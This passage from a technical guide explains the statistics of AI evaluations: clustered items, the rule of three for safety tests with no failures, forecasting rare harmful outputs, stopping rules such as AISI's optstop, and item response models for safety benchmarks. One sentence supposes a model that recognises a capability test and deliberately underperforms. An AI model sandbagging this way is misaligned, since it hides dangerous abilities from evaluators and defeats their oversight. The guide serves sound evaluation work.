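Comparing many models creates a further problem, because each comparison is another chance of a false positive. Nine models make 36 pairs, so if all nine were equally good, tests at the 5% level would still find one or two differences on average. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After a correction for the 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant. The answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test, and a paired one might have separated some of these models. A test of 100 items is far too small to detect gaps of that size.

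### Related items

These formulas assume independent items, but many tests contain clusters of related items, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs in one program. Each additional item in a cluster adds less information than the first.

For clusters of m items whose results have correlation ρ within a cluster, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

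design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective number of items is the number of items divided by the design effect. For 300 items in 30 clusters of ten, a within-cluster correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 and an effective number of 158. With a correlation of 1, the effective number is 30, the number of clusters. An evaluator who ignores the clusters uses a sample size of 300 in either case and gets an interval that is too narrow.

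Correlations between related trials can be high in practice. On the multilingual test MGSM, where accounting for clusters nearly doubled Miller's standard error, the correlation between versions of the same problem works out to about 0.28, which makes the 2,500 items equivalent to about 700 independent ones. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports an even larger effect in tests where models play strategic games. Many trials shared a game, a prompt and a history of earlier moves. Intervals that allowed for this were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals that treated the trials as independent. Since width falls with the square root of the sample size, each trial provided about one seventeenth as much information as an independent one.

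Miller's clustered standard error estimates the correlation from the results themselves:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here sᵢ is the result on item i, s̄ is the overall score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. If results in a cluster tend to fall above or below s̄ together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the items are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

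This works well when there are many clusters. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated clusters of five questions, with 2, 6, 20 and 60 clusters. In the smaller samples, the clustered normal interval contained the true rate less often than it should. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every size. Their simulated correlations were strong, often above 0.5, so the failure may be milder on other tests. One reason for the failure is that a handful of clusters gives a poor estimate of how much clusters vary. Anglin found that an accurate interval needs an adjustment for this as well as for the effective number of items. With six clusters, a standard adjustment replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.57.

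When the budget is small, trials are best spread over as many clusters as possible. Testing a model on 30 bugs from 30 programs gives a better estimate of its general debugging skill than testing it on 30 bugs from three programs.

### No failures in n trials

A safety test often ends with no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability is 5%:

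(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 20 trials it gives 15%, and the exact bound is 13.9%. With 300 trials both are about 1%. (The exact interval for 20 successes in 20 allowed a failure rate of up to 17%, because a two-sided interval reserves only 2.5% for each end.)

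The upper bound on the failure rate rises quickly once failures appear. It is about 1.6% after one failure in 300 trials and about 2.6% after three. A model that truly succeeds 99% of the time will average three failures in 300 trials and has only a 5% chance of having none. A model therefore has to be much more reliable than 99% to have a good chance of showing 99% reliability with 300 trials. If its true success rate is 99.9%, it has a 74% chance of completing all 300 without a failure.

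A METR researcher arrived at a similar number when considering how to measure the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time. That would take about 300 tasks in each band of task lengths, and the tasks would have to be highly diverse, since a narrow set could leave out the kind of task that the model fails. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of design mistakes, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and no number of trials would show 99% reliability.

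### What a clean result says about safety

The number of trials needed to detect a rare failure is inversely proportional to its rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many trials without a failure are needed to bring the chance of missing a given failure rate below 5%. The last column adds the cost at $100 a trial.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost |
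|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $3 million |

AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to detect failures that occur 1% of the time, but a model that responds harmfully to one request in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing all 520. Kaur argues that when a model passes every request, the laboratory should report the upper bound on its failure rate, 0.57%, instead of saying only that it observed no harmful outputs. For a model that handles a million similar requests a day, that bound allows up to 5,700 harmful responses daily.

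These numbers hold only for independent trials. Clustering is harder to correct for when no trial fails, because identical results contain no information about how strongly results within a cluster are correlated. The evaluator has to estimate that correlation from other data or assume a cautious value. Suppose 300 requests consist of ten rewordings each of 30 basic requests. If the model treats all rewordings of a request alike and there are zero failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%, not 1%.

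The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one trial. In Kaur's example, a human expert who sends a model a hundred probes, basing each on the response to the last, has run one trial of an attack campaign. A second trial would need a fresh start, with a different person or random seed. The unit can easily become unclear, as in Claude 2's model card, which reports that four of 328 harmful prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. This gives an exact interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for prompts. But the model answered each prompt five times. Users receive individual responses, so they would want to know the rate per response, and the card does not give the number of bad responses among the 1,640.

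Developers' reports of zero successes on dangerous tasks need the same care. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined some of them. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. An Anthropic result was a count of tasks, each with up to 30 attempts, and in a Google report each challenge allowed between 5 and 30 attempts. Using any of these counts as n in the rule of three would give a bound on something other than what it appears to describe.

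Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder than showing that it rarely misbehaves, because the evaluator must show that the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so 300 attempts capped at 10 million tokens would all have failed. The rule of three would correctly bound the success rate under that cap at 1%, but would give no information about the success rate under a larger one.

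Kaur proposes measuring this with a positive control, a model known to have the ability. Suppose a team's procedure draws out the ability in 90% of campaigns against the control. Two independent campaigns against a new model with the same ability would then both fail only 1% of the time. If the procedure works in only 30% of campaigns, both would fail 49% of the time, so two failures would mean very little. A few strong attempts can therefore give more evidence than hundreds of weak ones. This reasoning fails if the new model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms while the control does not, because the success rate against the control would then overstate the procedure's power to detect the ability in the new model.

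Even a large, well-designed test bounds the failure rate only for the kind of input it contains. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The benchmark prompts may still be close to what attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

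### Forecasting rare failures

Some newer methods improve on the rule of three by measuring more than a yes or no in each trial. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each query produces a harmful output, even if that probability is tiny. Suppose the model answers 1,000 queries once each and none produces harm. The rule of three treats these queries alike, even if a few have a 1 in 1,000 probability of producing harm and most have 1 in a billion. With estimates of those probabilities, the pattern among the riskiest queries hints at what a much larger set would contain.

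The method converts each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score increases. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the score that only a small share of queries, such as one in 100,000, would exceed.

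They tested this on Anthropic models with queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of sample sizes, some as small as 100 queries, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the rule of three could not have produced a forecast. Their method depends on ten data points and assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the queries the model receives in use.

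Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study rare outputs to a single query. They sample from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then reweight the results to estimate the original model's rate. This let them estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct testing needed. They also found that asking each query only once can miss harmful behavior. One small open model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of harmful queries when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

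Researchers developed both methods on short answers from models whose output probabilities or internal workings they could access. An outside evaluator of a frontier agent usually can't access either, and each sample may be a $100 run. For such evaluators, the rule of three remains the realistic starting point.

Developers also worry about kinds of failure that nobody has thought to count. The Good–Turing estimate, an old method from ecology, gives the approximate chance that the next test run reveals a new type of failure. If 200 runs reveal six types that each occurred exactly once, that chance is roughly 6/200, or 3%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it during testing. On records of real coding sessions, this bound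 was tighter than a simple one built from the Good–Turing estimate. Its basic form requires independent test inputs drawn from the same distribution as real use. An extension allows a different distribution, provided the developer knows how the two differ.

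## Dividing a budget between items and repeats, and stopping early

At $100 a trial, $20,000 pays for 200 items run once each or 33 items run six times each. The design whose score has the lower variance is more precise.

### Spreading a fixed number of trials

As in the five-item test, the variance of a score from n randomly drawn items with k repeats each has two parts:

variance of the score = (B + W/k)/n.

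B is the variance between items, and W is the average variance within an item. If pᵢ is the model's long-run success rate on item i and p is the average of these rates over the whole population of items, then B is the average of (pᵢ − p)² and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The two parts add because luck in the attempts averages zero on every item, so it is uncorrelated with difficulty. B and W sum to p(1 − p), so with one trial per item the formula reduces to the usual p(1 − p)/n.

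If the budget allows T trials, n is T/k and the variance becomes (kB + W)/T. Each additional repeat per item adds B to the numerator, so a fixed number of trials gives the most precise score for the wider population of items when every trial uses a new item. For the fixed benchmark, B drops out and the variance is W/T, as long as the evaluator spreads the trials evenly over the items.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains a suitable example. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 solves about a third every time, fails about a third every time, and sometimes solves the rest. If "sometimes" means half the time, then p is 50%, B is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 1/6, and W is (0 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 1/12. The half-widths of the 95% intervals are:

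| Design | Trials | Wider population | These items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items once | 200 | ±6.9 points | ±4.0 points |
| 100 items twice | 200 | ±8.9 points | ±4.0 points |
| 33 items six times | 198 | ±14.5 points | ±4.0 points |
| 33 items once | 33 | ±17.1 points | ±9.8 points |

Testing GPT-5 on 200 items instead of 33 halves the width of the interval for its performance on tasks of this kind. Starting from 33 items run once, running each five more times would cost $16,500 and narrow that interval by less than 3 points. The repeats are a better use of money if only those 33 tasks matter, because they then cut the standard error from 5 points to about 2.

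### When repeats pay

Even unlimited repeats would leave the variance at B/n, so they can reduce it by a factor of at most 1 + W/B. In the GPT-5 example that factor is 1.5, which would make the interval 18% narrower. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the factor for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. The median was 1.34, so unlimited repeats would narrow the median model's interval by 14%, and no model's interval would narrow by more than 23%. The gains are limited because models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Long agent tasks may vary more than these single-answer coding problems, which were run with a low randomness setting.

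New items are not free, however. If a new item costs c₁ to write and check, and a trial costs c₂, minimising the variance for a given budget gives the best number of repeats:

k = √((W/B) × (c₁/c₂)).

The human attempts at RE-Bench's seven research tasks cost roughly $8,100 per task. With $100 trials and the GPT-5 example's W/B of one half, the best number of repeats is about six. If ten models share the cost of each task, it falls to two. Misjudging the cost of a task widens the interval only a little. For the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues studied, five runs would give an interval 1.3% wider than the best design if problems were ten times as expensive as assumed, and 9% wider if they were a tenth as expensive.

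Sometimes an evaluator runs out of items. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed 200 items from the general knowledge test MMLU, where differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance. Its method for dividing a budget used all the items before addressing any other source of error, then varied the wording of the prompt. Running a single prompt many times does not show how much the wording affects the score.

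Repeats help more when the evaluator compares two similar models on the same items. The items' difficulty largely cancels out, so chance in each attempt is the main source of error. Wang found this pattern in most of the tests examined. In one case, two versions of a model trained from the same starting point attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the standard error from chance in the attempts was about six times that from the choice of tasks. At that ratio, running each task five times would narrow the interval for the difference by 53%. Using five times as many tasks would narrow it by 55%, but another 2,000 tasks of the same kind would be hard to find.

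Evaluators also need a few repeats per item to estimate how much further repeats would help, because one trial per item cannot separate B from W. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem. The variance of the observed item rates overstates B because it includes W/k, which the evaluator has to subtract. Even with six runs, a model that solves a task 95% of the time has a 74% chance of solving it every time, which would make the task look like one it never fails.

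### Using disagreement to bound the error

Suppose a model attempts 880 tasks once each and passes half. If it would pass those same tasks on every attempt, its score on the benchmark is exactly 50%. If it would pass every task about half the time, luck could have moved the score by 3 points. One attempt per task can't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator who wants a guaranteed interval has to allow for the second.

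*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) resolves this by repeating a random sample of the tasks. The target is a fixed table of outcomes, such as those from five planned runs on each of 880 tasks. With a budget of 1,100 runs, the evaluator picks one run at random for each task and a second for 220 randomly chosen tasks before seeing any results. The evaluator then counts the pairs in which the model passed once and failed once.

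That count limits how wrong the score can be. If the model passes a share pᵢ of the L planned runs on a task, the chance that two different runs disagree is

2L/(L − 1) × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

With five planned runs, the variance of a single draw is therefore 0.4 times the chance of disagreement. If disagreements are rare, the average variance is small, and so is the error in the score. Since the 220 pairs could by luck contain fewer disagreements than expected, the method replaces the observed count with an upper bound on its expected value. It then uses an inequality for sums of bounded variables to turn this bound into an interval for the score.

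In the simplest version of the method, the interval is ±1.0 point if none of the 220 pairs disagree and ±2.2 points if 11 do. With no repeats, a standard guaranteed bound for 880 tasks is ±4.6 points. Drawing 1,100 of the 4,400 planned runs purely at random gives about ±2.6 points when the score is 50%.

A 95% interval contains the score for the full table in at least 95% of the possible random selections, whatever outcomes the table contains and even if runs of the same task influence one another. This guarantee requires no statistical model of how the outcomes arose.

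Cheng and colleagues tested a sharper version on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, by replaying the random selection 1,000 times for each of 16 model configurations. With 1,100 outputs per configuration, the intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The method helped least with two DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, for which the intervals were 4% narrower in one case and 5% wider in the other. The pattern of errors suggests that these two models' results varied more from run to run. They may be the more relevant cases, because nearly all frontier models now reason at length.

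The method also needs many tasks. On artificial data with no disagreement and about a tenth of the tasks repeated, the simple version gave intervals 34% narrower than uniform sampling with 512 tasks but 31% wider with 128. On recorded agent runs, the sharper version gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 comparisons. The method is unlikely to help with an expensive test of a hundred tasks. The interval covers only the planned runs on these tasks, so an evaluator interested in other tasks must still add the uncertainty from B.

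### Why checking early breaks an ordinary interval

An evaluator could also save money by stopping as soon as the result looks clear, but repeatedly checking ordinary confidence intervals raises the chance of a false conclusion. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a model's success rate differs from 50%, and the true rate is 50%. After each batch of trials, the evaluator computes a 95% interval and stops if it excludes 50%. Each interval has about a 5% chance of excluding the true rate, but the evaluator checks several times and stops the first time this happens. With five equally spaced checks, the chance of a false conclusion is about 14%. It rises to about 19% with ten checks and 37% with 100, and it approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

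Stopping when the interval is narrow enough does less harm than stopping when it excludes a threshold, because the width depends mainly on the number of trials. But the width also depends on the score, so a chance run of successes or failures that pushes the score near 0 or 100% narrows the interval too soon. Methods that choose items as they go can also fail. *CELEUS* (2026) simulated CER-Eval, an earlier adaptive method that stopped once its interval was 5 points wide. CER-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time.

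The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each trial, constructed so that there is at least a 95% probability that every interval contains the true value. Ordinary confidence intervals have 95% coverage only at each sample size taken separately. With a confidence sequence, an evaluator can check the results after every trial and stop or extend the test for any reason, and the latest interval still has at least 95% coverage. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) show in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that having this coverage at any stopping time is equivalent to the definition of a confidence sequence.

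A simple construction, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses, divides the 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes. The interval after n trials gets a share

δₙ = 0.05 × 6/(π²n²),

and these shares add up to 5% over all n. Its half-width is √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)). After 200 trials that is ±19 points, compared with ±6.9 for an ordinary interval at a score of 50%. Better constructions cost less, and Howard and colleagues describe one that stays below twice the ordinary width over a very large range of sample sizes. Even so, an interval twice as wide needs four times as many trials to become as narrow as the ordinary one. In a practical case from *Bounded Loops* (2026), which concerns software for running agents, the upper bound on an error rate rose from 6.6% to 19.2% when it had to stay valid at every look.

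Evaluators who can decide in advance how often to look at the results can use group sequential testing, a method long used in clinical trials that widens the interval only enough to account for the planned looks. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) apply Stuart Pocock's version, which multiplies the standard error by the same number at every look. For five looks that number is 2.41 instead of 1.96, so the interval is 23% wider.

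Suppose the evaluator plans up to 200 trials in five batches of 40 and wants to know whether the model succeeds more than half the time. If the model solves 32 of the first 40 items, the adjusted interval runs from 65% to 95%. The whole interval is above 50%, so the evaluator can skip the other 160 trials and save $16,000. If the model's true rate were 55%, the test would probably run to the end, and the final interval would be wider than if the evaluator had checked the results only once, after all 200 trials.

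Measuring a score precisely enough to stop usually takes more trials than answering a yes-or-no question like this one. Arviv and colleagues saved 80% of the evaluation cost by stopping at ±2.5 points, but they used a collection of 31 benchmarks. At a score of 50%, even an ordinary confidence interval needs more than 1,500 independent trials to reach ±2.5 points.

### How optstop decides

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released optstop, a free tool that stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes and tests it. The evaluator first divides the test into groupings, typically one model on one benchmark, puts the items in random order, and sets a target width for the credible interval, for example 5 points for a 97% interval.

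As results arrive, optstop works at two levels:

1. For each item, it computes a credible interval for the model's success rate and stops repeating the item once the interval is narrow enough.
2. At regular points, it uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, which combines the items while letting their success rates differ, to estimate the average for the grouping.
3. It ends the grouping when the interval for that average is narrower than the target. If the target is out of reach, it can also stop when the width has almost ceased to shrink.

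Bayesian methods offer some protection against the problem with repeated checks, because the posterior depends on the data and the prior but not on the reason for stopping. A 95% credible interval therefore has the right coverage on average over the true rates that the prior describes, but it does not guarantee 95% coverage for any particular true rate.

Optstop has a safeguard for success rates near zero, where stopping early might miss a rare success. By default, if the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a 5-point target in effect becomes a 1-point target. In a test on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%, the tool stopped after 120 trials without the safeguard and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But Pilditch had set the safeguard to switch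 on below 10% for this test. At the default of 1%, an early estimate of 2.7% might not activate it. An evaluator looking for a rare dangerous ability should raise the threshold.

### What the savings mean

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten repeats. Three used pass-or-fail benchmarks on which older OpenAI models scored about 5%, 50% and 83%. The other six used a writing benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had to answer within 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens, and treated the scores either as grades from 0 to 10 or as a continuous scale. In every setting the model completed all the planned trials, while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. These are the stopping points, out of 2,000 trials (1,980 for the middle pass-or-fail setting):

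| Score type | Low performance | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 318 | 815 | about 460 |
| Grades from 0 to 10 | about 490 | 857 | 152 |
| Continuous | 54 | 142 | 100 |

The savings range from 57% to 97%. Continuous scores save the most because each one contains more information than a pass-or-fail result. The safeguard near zero had no effect because no model scored below 1%.

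According to the paper's abstract, overall conclusions were "equivalent to the full run". To test this, Pilditch compared each item's scores in the shortened and full runs. A setting counted as equivalent if the 94% interval for the average difference lay within ±2 points, or within a tenth of a grade for the 0 to 10 scores. Six of the nine settings met this criterion. Results for the other three, including two of the three pass-or-fail settings, were inconclusive. In a further statistical model that pooled all nine settings, the average difference was 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.2 to +0.3.

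The pooled result is good evidence that stopping early did not systematically raise or lower scores. It is weaker evidence about any single evaluation, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. The largest difference in a single setting was 2.2 points, which could reverse the order of two models with close scores. The shortened run is also part of the full run, so the two scores share data and would tend to agree anyway. In a separate check, samples of the same size with no stopping rule came similarly close to the full score. Much of the saving therefore comes from needing fewer trials than planned, and the tool helps by finding how many are needed.

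The comparison is also weak evidence about other items. In separate simulations, the tool's 94% intervals contained the true average for the wider population of items only about 80% of the time. Most of this gap seems to arise because the tool's interval is for the average success rate on the items it has run, so it ignores the chance variation in which items were chosen. B and W/k were equal in the simulations, and a 94% interval that ignores B should then cover the wider population's average about 82% of the time.

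In the middle pass-or-fail setting, optstop needed 815 trials on 198 science questions to reach its target. If the success rates were spread as in the GPT-5 example, one pass through the questions would have estimated the success rate for the wider population of questions to within ±7 points, and the remaining 617 trials would have improved that only to ±6. An evaluator interested in science questions in general could then have stopped much earlier than optstop did.

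The percentages saved depend heavily on the original plan of ten repeats per item. If the plan had been to run each of the 200 items once, the three pass-or-fail settings and two of the three graded ones would not have stopped early. The other four settings would have saved between 24% and 73%. Savings also depend on the target width. In another test with 1,500 planned trials, optstop used 608 trials with a 5-point target and 117 with a 20-point target.

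AISI acknowledges that leaner designs may save fewer trials but points out that saving even a few can be worth a lot when each is long and expensive. A pass-or-fail agent test with a budget of 200 trials usually can't narrow the interval to a width of 5 points. With a target width of 20 points and a success rate near 50%, an ordinary 97% interval needs about 118 independent trials, so stopping there would still save roughly $8,000 at $100 per trial.

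## Choosing informative items with item response models

If every earlier model solved an item, the new model will probably solve it too, and a $100 trial to confirm this is mostly wasted. A trial on an item that about half of the earlier models failed would be more informative. Evaluators often still have earlier models' results on each item, and can use them to choose items for a new model and interpret its results. Statisticians call this borrowing, because the estimate for one model gains precision from data on others. A common tool for borrowing is the item response model, which comes from educational testing and predicts success from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties.

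### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter version gives the probability that a model solves an item as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability, and a and b describe the item. The difficulty b is on the same scale as ability, and a model whose ability equals b succeeds half the time. The discrimination a sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. With a = 1, a model one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above succeeds 88% of the time. With a = 2, these figures are 88% and 98%. If a is close to zero, weak and strong models do about equally well, so the item is nearly useless for telling them apart.

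The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts usually assume that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model with θ = 2 is then two standard deviations above the average earlier model.

The one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, has fewer numbers to estimate because it gives every item the same discrimination, treating all items as equally good at separating models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted both versions to eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold between items within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the one-parameter version on all eight. The one-parameter version still scored better on seven under one criterion with a heavy penalty for extra parameters, which the researchers attribute to the size of the penalty.

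### From earlier results to a predicted score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a table with a row for each earlier model and a column for each item, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
2. Fit a and b for every item, by finding the values that make the recorded results most probable.
3. Run the new model on a few items.
4. Keep a and b fixed and find the θ that best explains the new results.
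5. Calculate P for every item at that θ, and average these probabilities to predict the full score.

Suppose that a new model attempts five items with a = 1 and difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and solves the three easiest. When all items have the same discrimination, the best-fitting θ makes the expected number of successes equal the observed number, which here gives θ = 0.59. If the full benchmark has 200 items of difficulty −1, 200 of difficulty 0 and 100 of difficulty 2, the model should solve 83%, 64% and 20% of them, for a predicted score of 63%. Five items give only a rough estimate. The standard error of θ is 1.1, and lowering or raising θ by that much changes the predicted score to 41% or 80%.

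The table of earlier results can cost far more than the new trials. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed about a million answers, which is affordable when each answer is short. But running 30 earlier models on an agent test with 100 tasks would cost $60,000 at $20 per trial. Borrowing from earlier results saves money mainly when someone has already paid for them and kept them.

Analysts also cannot use the table to estimate how hard an item is if every earlier model failed it. They usually drop such items before fitting, but a stronger new model may solve some of them.

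### How much information an item carries

Suppose the new model attempts n items that all have the same a and b. Its success rate has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/n), as for any success rate. To convert this into an error in θ, the evaluator needs the slope of the curve, which is aP(1 − P): a small change in θ changes P by that multiple. Dividing the standard error by the slope gives

standard error of θ = √(P(1 − P)/n) / (aP(1 − P)) = 1/√(n × a²P(1 − P)).

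Each item thus contributes a²P(1 − P), which is called its information. For a set of different items, the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of their total information. With a = 1:

| Item | Chance of success | Information | Items needed for a standard error of 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the model's ability | 50% | 0.25 | 30 |
| One unit too easy | 73% | 0.20 | 38 |
| Two units too easy | 88% | 0.10 | 71 |
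| Three units too easy | 95% | 0.05 | 166 |

Items that are too hard lose information at the same rate. Discrimination matters even more, because its value is squared in the information formula. A matched item with a = 2 carries as much information as four matched items with a = 1. But the more discriminating item has this advantage only near its difficulty. Two units away, it carries 0.07, less than the 0.10 of an item with a = 1 at the same distance.

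Evaluators usually want a score, so the error in θ must be converted to percentage points. Suppose a third of a benchmark's items match the new model's ability, a third are two units too easy and a third are two units too hard, all with a = 1. The model's true score is 50%, and the average slope is 0.15. A plain score on 30 random items has a standard error of 9.1 points. Using the same 30 answers to estimate θ reduces the error to 7.1 points, because the item response model accounts for the difficulty of the items drawn. With 30 matched items, the error falls to 5.6 points. A plain score would need an effective sample size of about 80 random trials to be as precise. These errors apply only to the fixed-benchmark target.

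### Fixed and adaptive tests

An evaluator can use item information to build a short fixed test. They select items that are informative across the range of abilities seen in earlier models, then give the same items to every new model.

An adaptive test chooses items for each model separately. It typically starts by assuming the model has average ability, runs the most informative item at that level, then updates its ability estimate θ and uses it to choose the next item. A success usually leads to a harder item and a failure to an easier one. The test ends when the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

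Adaptive tests get more information from each trial, but they have to run one trial at a time. Thirty tasks of eight hours each would take ten days in sequence, while a fixed test can run them all at once. A fixed test also gives two models the same items, which the paired comparisons need.

When items differ in cost, it is sensible to choose those that give the most information per dollar. A matched item that costs $200 gives 0.25 units of information, or 0.00125 per dollar. A $50 item that is two units too easy gives about 0.0021 per dollar, so it is the better choice even though each trial gives less information.

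### The first short benchmarks

Two projects from 2024 made these methods popular for language models. *tinyBenchmarks* picked 100 items per benchmark, partly by grouping items that had produced similar results across earlier models. On MMLU, its best method predicted the full score with an average error under 2 points. If a model scores around 50%, its score on 100 random items would be off by about 4 points on average, so it would take at least 400 random items to match that accuracy. The other project, metabench, divided the range of abilities into bands and picked the most informative item for each.

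*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) then added adaptive selection and tested it on versions of six models saved at different stages of training. One measure was the distance between the rankings from a short test and those implied by other benchmarks. Averaged over four comparisons, this distance was 16.9 for plain scores on random items, 10.6 for ability estimates from random items, and 8.7 with adaptive selection. Most of the improvement therefore came from estimating ability instead of using plain scores. Adaptive selection mattered more for stability. It gave the steadiest estimates from one saved version to the next on all six benchmarks, whereas ability estimates from random items were less steady than plain scores on three.

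### Tests on safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 models on 5,255 items about harmful requests, excessive refusals and truthfulness. They fitted the item response model to a random three quarters of the models, predicted the full scores of the rest, and repeated this 20 times. They put random item sets through the same prediction step, so any difference in error came from the choice of items.

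A fixed test of 25 chosen items was built for each of three abilities. The typical error for refusal strictness was 4.7 points, compared with 6.2 for 25 random items. For truthfulness it was 4.1 compared with 4.8, and for harm that depends on context it was 6.5 compared with 6.7. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, the three tests were about as accurate as tests of 43, 34 and 27 random items, respectively.

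The paper also reports that about ten adaptive items can replace several individual benchmarks, cutting costs by 97% to 99%. Ten random items would cut costs by just as much, but the adaptive items had 18% to 34% lower error on three benchmarks. By the same square-root rule, ten adaptive items were about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones.

The advantage shrinks as tests get longer. With 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. One likely reason is that sampling error keeps falling as a random sample grows, while errors in the fitted curves remain. On a combined score for all eight benchmarks, adaptive selection kept its advantage for longer, and random selection needed roughly 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones.

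Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied rankings instead of scores in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They used six benchmarks with results from 29 to 82 models, and each time held out ten models to test the method. The table shows how many adaptively chosen items they needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark, where 1 means the same order.

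| Benchmark | All items | Adaptive items needed | Rank correlation with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.97 |

Adaptive selection needed only six items on AIR-Bench, but about 50 random items ranked the models just as well. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that the benchmark has few highly discriminating items, so adaptive selection soon uses them up. On HarmBench, adaptive selection brought no benefit. On SafetyBench, random selection reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection was still at 0.82 after 3,000. A high rank correlation is also easier to reach when the ten models differ widely, so a test that orders them correctly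 may still fail to separate two similar frontier models.

The same study suggests that ability estimates can separate models whose scores are all near the ceiling. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The highest values may be imprecise. When P is close to 1, P(1 − P) is close to the chance of failure, so with a = 1 the total information is roughly the expected number of failures. A model that fails one item in 1,000 has a standard error of about one unit on θ, even after 1,000 trials.

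### Using the text of stored answers

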